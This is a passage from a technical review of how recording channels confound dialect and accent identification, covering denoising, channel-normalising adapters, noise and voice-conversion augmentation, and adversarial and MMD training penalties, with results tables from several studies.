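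Generative enhancers carry a further risk because they produce new speech instead of applying a mask to the original recording. *PASE* (2025) warns that they can produce the wrong speech sounds in severe noise. Saijo and colleagues found signs that the performance of generative enhancers depends on the language, and suspect that listeners gave some of them high scores because the output sounded natural, whether or not the words were right. A generative enhancer could replace a regional vowel with one more common in its training data, and the result would still sound clean.

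Denoising audio can increase speech recognition errors. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, ran 500 mock medical consultations through one neural enhancer and four recognisers, with nine kinds of added noise and with none. Enhancement increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition. It raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8% in loud background noise, and raised the four recognisers' rates by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points even without added noise. *BanglaTalk* (2025) reports a 1.27% increase for Bengali regional dialects, and suggests that strong denoising can remove cues needed to transcribe them. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* compared small groups of native and non-native English speakers recorded inside MRI scanners. Enhancement changed the gap in word errors between the groups, but the change depended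 on both the enhancer and the recogniser.

### Enhancement in language identification

No published study appears to have tested enhancement specifically on accent or dialect identification. The nearest is the experiment by Sibbern Frederiksen and colleagues, who used NIST's 2017 evaluation of 14 languages and varieties in five groups, including Arabic and English. The training data were telephone calls, and the test data came from two sources. They compared their network with a classical method that needs no training. These are the detection costs of their best system, where lower is better:

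| Enhancement | Telephone and radio | Internet video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.248 |
| Classical | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Neural | 0.166 | 0.220 |

The neural method reduced the cost on noisy video by 11% and hardly changed results on the telephone and radio recordings, while the classical method made results on those recordings worse. The comparison favours the neural method because it was trained with noise from the evaluation's own development videos.

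Without enhancement, adapting the system separately to each source lowered the average cost from 0.234 to 0.206. With neural enhancement, it lowered the cost only half as much, from 0.207 to 0.193. Enhancement probably made the two sources more alike, but nobody tested this by training a classifier to tell them apart. The costs also combine all five groups, so they don't show whether enhancement helps to distinguish two varieties of English, for example.

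### Hakka speech on eight channels

One can also try to correct the embeddings instead of cleaning the audio. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation*, using Hakka Across Taiwan, a corpus of about 183 hours of speech in Hakka, a Chinese language. The speech was recorded simultaneously on eight channels: a studio condenser microphone, a lapel microphone, a PC microphone, an iPhone, an Android phone, a webcam and the two sides of a stereo recorder.

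They first trained a small version of Whisper on each channel in turn and tested every model on all eight. These are some of the character error rates:

| Training channel | Condenser test | Android test | Webcam test | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser | 1.64% | 2.54% | 4.40% | 2.50% |
| Android phone | 1.42% | 1.62% | 3.08% | 1.73% |
| Webcam | 1.14% | 1.44% | 2.32% | 1.45% |
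| All except webcam | 1.04% | 1.29% | 2.48% | 1.36% |

The webcam was the hardest channel for every model, including the one trained on it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the damage a channel does to the signal matters more than mismatch. Mismatch still seems to matter, since no other model did as well on the webcam as the one trained on it. Surprisingly, of the eight single-channel models, the webcam model had the lowest error on every channel and the condenser model had the highest, so training on poor audio apparently made the recogniser more robust.

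Their normalisation method inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, into Whisper's encoder and leaves the rest of the encoder fixed. The original encoder receives an utterance from the condenser microphone, and the adapted one receives the same utterance from any of seven channels. Training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs:

‖adapted(utterance on channel r) − original(utterance on condenser)‖²

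This training used no webcam recordings. Swapping in the adapted encoder reduced the average error of each of the nine recognisers by a relative 5% to 12%, and it also helped on webcam recordings. When the team then retrained the second half of Whisper, which produces the text, to suit the new embeddings, the error of the model in the table's last row fell from 1.36% to 1.04% on average and from 2.48% to 1.70% on the webcam.

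The gains were smaller in another language. The team used a Taiwanese collection that *Disentangling the Impacts of Language and Channel Variability on Speech Separation Networks* (2022) describes as 200 speakers recorded on six channels at once. Swapping the encoder lowered the average error by only 1% or 2%, and by 5% in the one case where they also retrained the second half.

The design would suit accent research well because both versions of an utterance have the same speaker, words and accent, so the adapters have no dialect label to associate with a microphone. A team whose data has only one channel per dialect could train adapters on a separate collection of simultaneous recordings, such as the German one with four microphones, then apply them to its own data.

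It is unknown whether the channel would disappear completely. Huang and colleagues show, for a sample utterance from each language, that the adapted embeddings of the Android recording are closer to those of the condenser recording, in both speech and silence. They did not test whether the channel could still be identified from the embeddings. They also measured only transcription, and a recogniser can transcribe a character correctly even if its embeddings lose the vowel quality that marks a region. An accent team would therefore have to check that its classifier still works on the condenser recordings after the adaptation.

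### Process every dialect identically, then test again

Recordings of every dialect should go through the same processing steps, with the same settings and in the same order, in both training and test data. Denoising only the noisy southern recordings would leave artefacts that a classifier could use to identify southern speech. Even identical processing is not enough, as the gating example shows, because the program changes noisy files more than quiet ones.

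The team should therefore test again, on the processed files, whether a classifier can predict the dialect from measurements of recording quality alone, and whether one can predict it from the pauses. Both classifiers need retraining on processed audio. An old one might fail only because the files have changed, which would wrongly suggest that the processing had worked. The pause markings should come from the original recordings, since a denoiser can silence a faint consonant and so change what a speech detector counts as a pause.

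If either score remains well above chance, the processing has not removed the cue. Even if both fall to chance, the filter may still be present in the vowels, and one dialect may have lost more consonants than another. To check for lost consonants, the team can add each collection's typical noise to the same clean clips, denoise them, and compare how many consonants remain.

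## Training models to rely less on the channel

If a channel cue survives cleaning, a team can still try to stop the model from using it. The team can randomly change the recording conditions, or even the voices, of the training clips while keeping their dialect labels. It can also penalise the model during training when its embeddings reveal the channel.

### Adding noise, rooms and codecs

Augmentation means training on altered copies of clips, usually alongside the originals. To imitate a room, a program convolves the clip with an impulse response from that room. To imitate background noise, it adds a noise recording multiplied by a gain g. If the speech has power P_x, the noise has power P_n, and the desired signal-to-noise ratio is S decibels, then

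g = √(P_x / (P_n · 10^(S/10)))

The program imitates a telephone call by reducing the clip's bandwidth, then encoding and decoding it with a telephone codec. For a transcription task in NADI 2026, Sullivan and colleagues imitated very poor connections by converting clips to 4,000 samples a second and back to 16,000, which removes everything above 2,000 hertz.

The program has to choose the alteration independently of the dialect:

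P(alteration | north) = P(alteration | south)

A team can easily break this rule by accident. With 900 northern and 100 southern clips, it might even out the numbers by making eight noisy copies of every southern clip. Each dialect then has 900 clips, but 800 of the southern ones have added noise and none of the northern ones do. A classifier that labels clips with added noise as southern and all others as northern would get 89% of the southern clips and all the northern ones right, for a UAR of 94%.

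Augmentation that follows the rule can weaken an existing shortcut without removing it. Suppose the northern recordings have a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels and the southern ones 15. Adding noise 10 decibels below the speech lowers these ratios to 10.0 and 8.8, so the difference shrinks from 15 decibels to about 1. But the noise also covers quiet consonants.

Differences in bandwidth are harder to hide. If all the northerners were recorded in a studio and all the southerners over the telephone, sending a random half of the clips through a simulated telephone line would leave half of the northern clips with full bandwidth and none of the southern ones. The rule "full bandwidth means north" would still have a UAR of 75%. Sending every clip through the simulated line would remove the difference in bandwidth, but the southern speech would then have passed through two telephone lines and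 the northern speech through one.

### Voice conversion by nearest neighbours

Voice conversion changes more of the recording, because it resynthesises an utterance in another person's voice. Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper (2023), in *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors*, introduced a simple method called kNN-VC:

1. The pretrained network WavLM converts the source utterance and some speech from the target speaker into vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds.
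2. For each source vector, the program finds the four most similar vectors in the target speaker's recordings and averages them.
3. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from such vectors, produces the converted utterance.

The method works because WavLM gives similar vectors to similar speech sounds, so an *ee* in the source usually retrieves an *ee* from the target speaker. It needs no transcripts, so it suits dialects without a standard spelling. There must be enough target speech to cover the sounds in the source. Baas and colleagues found that five minutes of target speech worked about as well as eight, but more complex converters did better with less than 30 seconds.

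A team can use voice conversion as augmentation by converting clips of every dialect into the same few voices, so that the voice no longer predicts the dialect in the converted clips.

### Arabic dialects in four unfamiliar domains

Abdullah, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Conversion Improves Cross-Domain Robustness for Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification*, tested voice conversion on the five-way MGB-3 task. They fine-tuned the pretrained network MMS on the task's Al Jazeera broadcasts and on copies converted to other voices. The target voices were Arabic readers of LibriVox audiobooks, with about a minute of speech each.

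They also built a test set called MADIS-5, with about 12 hours of speech from local radio, TEDx talks, television dramas and theatre plays. A native speaker with a doctorate in computational linguistics labelled the 4,854 clips, and a second native speaker checked them. The two agreed on every regional dialect, but for 2.3% of the radio clips they disagreed on whether the speech was dialect or Standard Arabic.

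None of the test clips went through augmentation or conversion. These are the accuracies, where chance is about 20%:

| Training clips | MGB-3 test | Radio | TEDx | Dramas | Theatre | Average of the four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.9% | 67.6% | 69.2% | 54.1% | 49.9% | 60.2% |
| + masking and time stretching | 78.8% | 70.2% | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| + changed pitch | 80.6% | 70.5% | 76.7% | 58.0% | 61.4% | 66.6% |
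| + room responses | 77.9% | 71.8% | 76.4% | 52.3% | 50.2% | 62.7% |
| + noise and music | 79.4% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 51.3% | 59.8% | 66.8% |
| + all four augmentations | 81.6% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 63.7% | 60.1% | 70.8% |
| + one converted voice | 82.2% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 67.8% | 62.6% | 72.7% |
| + four converted voices | 85.3% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 77.9% | 70.5% | 80.7% |

Converting the training speech into four voices raised the average by 20 points, about twice as much as all the standard augmentations combined. Both training sets were five times the size of the original, so the amount of data does not explain the advantage. But the standard augmentations did not include codecs or reduced bandwidth, and augmentations that imitated recording channels more fully might have done better.

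A comparison with text classifiers suggests that the speech model trained on the originals did worse on the new recordings mostly because of how they sounded. Its score fell from 75.9% on the MGB-3 test to 60.2% on the four domains, while the score of a language model given only automatic transcripts fell from 62.7% to 59.6%. If the new clips had simply contained fewer dialect words, the text model's score should have fallen more.

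### Shared voices and separate voices

To find out why conversion helped, Abdullah and colleagues trained two more models on converted speech alone. For one, they converted all five dialects into the same 12 voices. For the other, they converted the same utterances but gave each dialect its own 12 voices.

With shared voices, accuracy was 83.4% on the MGB-3 test and 76.6% on the four domains. With separate voices, accuracy was 27.3% and 24.3%, not far above chance. The model trained with separate voices could label its training clips by voice, and the test clips contained none of those voices. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that neural networks use speaker identity as a shortcut when it predicts the dialect.

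The experiment shows that MMS can fail almost completely to learn dialects when an easier cue is available. The model trained on the original broadcasts may not have relied on voices nearly as much. The broadcasts have far more than 12 speakers per dialect, so memorising voices would have been harder, and that model still labelled 76% of the test clips correctly.

It is also unclear whether the easier cue was the speaker or the recording. Abdullah and colleagues did not test this, so the argument here is an inference from how kNN-VC works. LibriVox readers are volunteers who generally use their own equipment, so each target voice probably came with its own microphone and room. kNN-VC builds its output from vectors of the target reader's recordings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive and High-Fidelity Matching Algorithm for Retrieval-Based Accent Conversion* that output assembled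 this way keeps the texture and spectral detail of the real recordings. *FunAudioLLM* (2024) describes a different speech generator that uses the spectrogram of a sample recording partly to keep the acoustic environment consistent.

If kNN-VC also carries over the sound of the microphone, the separate voices gave each dialect its own 12 recording conditions. The model could have learned the voices, the recording conditions, or the readers' own pronunciation.

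The same uncertainty applies to the successful models. When dialects share voices, they also share the recording conditions of those voices, so the gains may come partly from removing the correlation between dialect and channel. Added noise had a large effect on the radio results, which suggests that recording conditions mattered there.

A cleaner test would use target speakers recorded on two microphones at once, as in the German and Hakka collections. An experimenter could give every dialect the same voices but take each dialect's target recordings from a different microphone. If accuracy collapsed, the channel would be responsible. To test the effect of the speaker instead, the experimenter could give each dialect different voices, all recorded on one microphone in one room, though the readers' pronunciation would still vary.

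Conversion may not completely remove the source recording's channel either. If a telephone line has cut off the high frequencies of an *s*, the converter might retrieve an *f* from the target speaker. The converted southern clips would then contain clean but wrong consonants, which a model could learn as features of the dialect.

### Accents of English and German

Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings*, applied conversion to 13 English accents, including Scottish, Filipino and New Zealand English. The clips came from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and no test speaker appeared in training. For every training clip, they made two copies in random voices. They compared kNN-VC with RVC, another retrieval-based converter:

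| Model | Training clips | F-score, new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing accent classifier | Originals | 0.55 |
| Existing accent classifier | + RVC voices | 0.60 |
| Existing accent classifier | + kNN-VC voices | 0.65 |
| Classifier on non-timbral embeddings | Originals | 0.66 |
| Classifier on non-timbral embeddings | + kNN-VC voices | 0.66 |

The best score, 0.66, came without conversion, from embeddings designed to capture rhythm, intonation and accent but not timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice. A microphone's filter also alters timbre, so these embeddings might be less sensitive to the channel too, but Bakari and colleagues did not test this. Their results also don't separate the effects of speaker and channel, because Common Voice volunteers record on their own devices and a new speaker usually means a new microphone.

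The existing classifier comes from *AccentBox* (Zhong, Richmond and colleagues, 2024) and had already been trained with added noise and changes of speed. In their tests, this raised the F-score on new speakers only from 0.46 to 0.48. kNN-VC brought a considerably larger additional gain.

Voice conversion seems to help most when there are few speakers per class. Gutscher and Pucher (2025), in *Audio-Based Classification and Geographic Regression of Austrian Dialects*, trained models to recognise which of 108 places a speaker came from. Each place had only two to four speakers, so a model could do almost as well in training by learning the individual speakers as by learning the local dialects. Gutscher and Pucher converted each speaker's recordings into 50 voices of Standard Austrian German speakers. This raised accuracy from 32.3% to 52.1% when they grouped the predicted places into six dialect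 areas. They made this comparison on only one of their ten divisions of the speakers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

*Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion* (Fischbach, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) reported smaller gains for 20 German dialect groups. The 574 speakers had translated the same 40 sentences into their dialects, and the team repeated the experiment with 250 random speaker-disjoint splits. Adding copies of the recordings converted to a single voice raised the average F-score by about 0.03 within each of three age groups, but only from 0.404 to 0.412 with all ages together. In the combined data, conversion was not significantly better than hiding random frequency bands and cutting out short segments. The three methods together reached 0.420. The splits all draw on the same speakers, so their results are not independent and the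 significance tests may exaggerate how certain the gains are.

### When conversion changes the accent

The German study also measured how conversion changed the voices. Average pitch and intonation barely changed, and Fischbach and colleagues conclude that RVC preserves the features that convey dialect. But the average first formant rose from 536 to 624 hertz, or 17%. In the earlier comparison of British and American English, a rise half as large was enough to move the average British *kit* vowel across the threshold. Because every dialect had the same target voice, a uniform shift would not create a shortcut. But if the converter moved some vowels more than others, it could have reduced the differences between dialects.

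The converter can remove an accent because it replaces each sound with the nearest one in the target speaker's recordings. *Training-Free Voice Conversion with Factorized Optimal Transport* (Lobashev, Yermekova and Larchenko, 2025) reports that kNN-VC can turn a rolled *r* into a guttural one when the target speaker uses the guttural sound. It also reports that kNN-VC's quality drops with only about a minute of target speech, the amount that Abdullah and colleagues used. One minute contains 3,000 vectors, which may not include a rare consonant.

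Wang and colleagues use this effect on purpose. Their system retrieves sounds from speakers of the desired accent and then restores the original speaker's voice. Much the same retrieval step can therefore preserve or replace an accent, depending on the target recordings and the WavLM layer used for matching.

Arabic is a demanding test because many converters were trained mostly on European languages. In *EZ-Ar-VC*, Hamed, Arigala and colleagues (2026) ran Arabic speech through six converters. They estimated the pronunciation before and after conversion with a phoneme recogniser and measured the distance between the two, where 0 means no change. For uvular consonants, which speakers make at the back of the mouth, the distance was 0.22 with kNN-VC and 0.54 with EZ-VC. For pharyngeal consonants, made in the throat, it was 0.14 with kNN-VC and 0.42 with EZ-VC. Retraining EZ-VC on Arabic, English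 and French lowered its distances to 0.14 for uvular consonants and 0.13 for pharyngeal ones.

Of the converters without Arabic training, kNN-VC preserved pronunciation best, and ten Arabic-speaking listeners also rated its accent the most native-like. This supports Abdullah and colleagues' choice of kNN-VC, although Hamed and colleagues had much more speech for each target voice. The controlled test supports the choice more strongly, because a model trained only on speech converted into shared voices labelled 83% of natural test clips correctly. The conversions must therefore have kept a good deal of dialect information.

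Other ways of changing a voice can remove almost all of the accent. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that disguise speakers to protect their privacy. An accent classifier labelled 57% of the original clips correctly, with chance at 8%. Its accuracy fell to 28% on clips processed by a system based on a neural codec, to 10% with a system that transcribes the speech and reads the text aloud in a new voice, and to 8% with one that reduces speech to a limited set of sound codes.

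With the transcribing system, the classifier recognised the accent in 67% of the Canadian clips and 32% of the American ones, but in at most 13% for any other accent. The paper attributes this to the North American speech in the system's training data. Augmenting with such a system would produce clips that are labelled "Scottish" but sound Canadian. Teams should therefore check the accent in a sample of converted clips before training on them, preferably with native listeners. An accent classifier can help, but its accuracy may drop partly because converted speech sounds unfamiliar. In accent identification tests by Bakari and colleagues, accuracy was 56% on the original clips, 50% after kNN-VC and 48% after RVC.

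### Penalising embeddings that reveal the channel

Domain-adversarial training leaves the audio alone and changes the objective. The model has an encoder, which produces the embedding, and two small classifiers that receive it. One predicts the dialect and the other, called the adversary, predicts the channel. The adversary trains to minimise its own cross-entropy loss, L_channel. The encoder and the dialect classifier train to minimise

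L_dialect − λ · L_channel

The minus sign lowers the encoder's loss when the adversary does badly. λ sets how much this counts compared with recognising the dialect. With two equally common channels, an adversary with no useful information gives each a probability of 50%, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

The encoder can push the adversary's loss above 0.69 by making it confidently wrong, but the embedding then still contains the channel with the labels reversed. A variant avoids this by rewarding uncertainty instead of error. Bakari and colleagues use it to suppress speaker identity, with the loss

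L_accent + λ · KL(p_speaker ‖ U)

Here p_speaker is the adversary's probability for each speaker, and U gives every speaker the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows as p_speaker becomes less uniform. Replacing the speaker labels with channel labels would turn this into a channel penalty.

Zhong and colleagues added a similar penalty after narrowing the embedding to 64 numbers. The narrowing raised the F-score on new speakers from 0.48 to 0.55. The penalty left the score at 0.55, although clips by the same speaker formed slightly looser clusters in the embeddings. Limiting how much the embedding could hold therefore helped more than penalising one kind of content.

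The other approach is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how differently two sets of embeddings are distributed and needs no adversary. It uses a kernel, a function k(u, v) that gives the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. If a and a′ are studio embeddings and b and b′ are telephone embeddings, then

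MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

and the training loss is

L_dialect + λ · MMD²

The discrepancy is zero if embeddings from different channels are on average as similar as embeddings from the same channel. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with studio values of −1 and 1 and telephone values of −3 and 3. Both sets have a mean of zero, so subtracting the means would change nothing. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within the studio set, 0.50 within the telephone set and 0.07 between the two, so MMD² is 0.93. Equalising the average spectra of the Arabic telephone calls failed because the distributions still had different shapes, and MMD with this kernel penalises differences in shape.

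Both methods need a channel label for every training clip the penalty applies to. After training, the team should fit a new channel classifier to the finished embeddings, since the adversary may have failed to identify the channel only because it was too weak.

### When channel and dialect nearly coincide

Each of these penalties pushes the embeddings of all studio clips and all telephone clips towards the same distribution. If the mix of dialects differs between the two channels, a model that recognises dialect perfectly cannot make these distributions match.

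In the balancing example, dialect A had 90 studio clips and 10 telephone clips, and dialect B had 20 and 80. If the embedding contained no information about the channel, a classifier using it could be at most 68% accurate. It would have to answer "A" for the same share of studio clips as telephone clips, while a perfect classifier would answer "A" for 90 of the 110 studio clips (82%) and only 10 of the 90 telephone clips (11%). No shared rate gives better accuracy than 82%. At that rate, the classifier would answer "A" for about 74 telephone clips, and at least 64 of those answers would be wrong because only 10 telephone clips are from dialect A.

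The penalty therefore removes some evidence for dialect along with the channel information. A smaller λ removes less of both. If every clip of dialect A came from the studio and every clip of dialect B from the telephone, removing all channel information would reduce accuracy to 50%.

Comparing the channels separately within each dialect avoids the conflict:

L_dialect + λ · Σ_d MMD²(studio clips of d, telephone clips of d)

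A perfect dialect classifier can satisfy this version, since it only requires that northerners in the studio resemble northerners on the telephone, and likewise for southerners. Reweighting the clips also resolves the conflict. But both methods depend on the ten telephone clips of dialect A, and neither works if a combination of dialect and channel is missing.

### Mixed noise conditions in language identification

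Derrida and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training in their experiment on French, Spanish, German and Mandarin. They trained on three of their four conditions, with 1,500 clips from each, and tested on the one they had left out. Each method had the same number of attempts to find good settings. These are the accuracies when they chose the settings without using the left-out condition:

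| Condition left out of training | Ordinary training | MMD | Domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 93.7% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Background conversation | 81.8% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Wind | 75.2% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Clipping and distortion | 92.3% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Average | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Neither method consistently beat ordinary training. MMD did best on clean and distorted speech but was 3.5 points worse than ordinary training on wind, the hardest condition. The averages differed by less than a point.

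Training on a mixture of conditions sometimes helped on its own. Ordinary training on three conditions gave 75.2% on wind, while models trained on a single condition other than wind averaged 68.5%. On background conversation, training on the mixture did slightly worse than the average for training on a single condition.

A larger test with 126 languages showed the limits of a mixture more clearly. Derrida and colleagues retrained an existing language identification model on three conditions, then tested it on speech that had passed through LPC-10, a low-bitrate codec not used in that training. On the FLEURS recordings, accuracy was 68.7% with ordinary training, 70.1% with MMD and 68.6% with the adversarial method. A model trained on LPC-10 speech reached 92.2%. For a dialect recogniser that will handle telephone calls, augmenting the training data with the codecs those calls use may therefore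 matter more than the choice of training objective.

As in the single-condition experiments, the noise and distortion were unrelated to language, so ordinary training did not teach the models a channel shortcut. These results therefore concern mismatch, and they do not show whether the penalties would remove a shortcut.

The missing test could use the same four conditions. An experimenter could add wind to 80% of the French and German training clips and 20% of the Spanish and Mandarin ones, then reverse the proportions for testing. If each language had the same number of clips, a penalty that removed all information about the wind would limit accuracy on the training data to at most 70%, for the same reason as in the two-dialect example. The experiment should therefore also include a penalty that compares windy and clean clips within each language.
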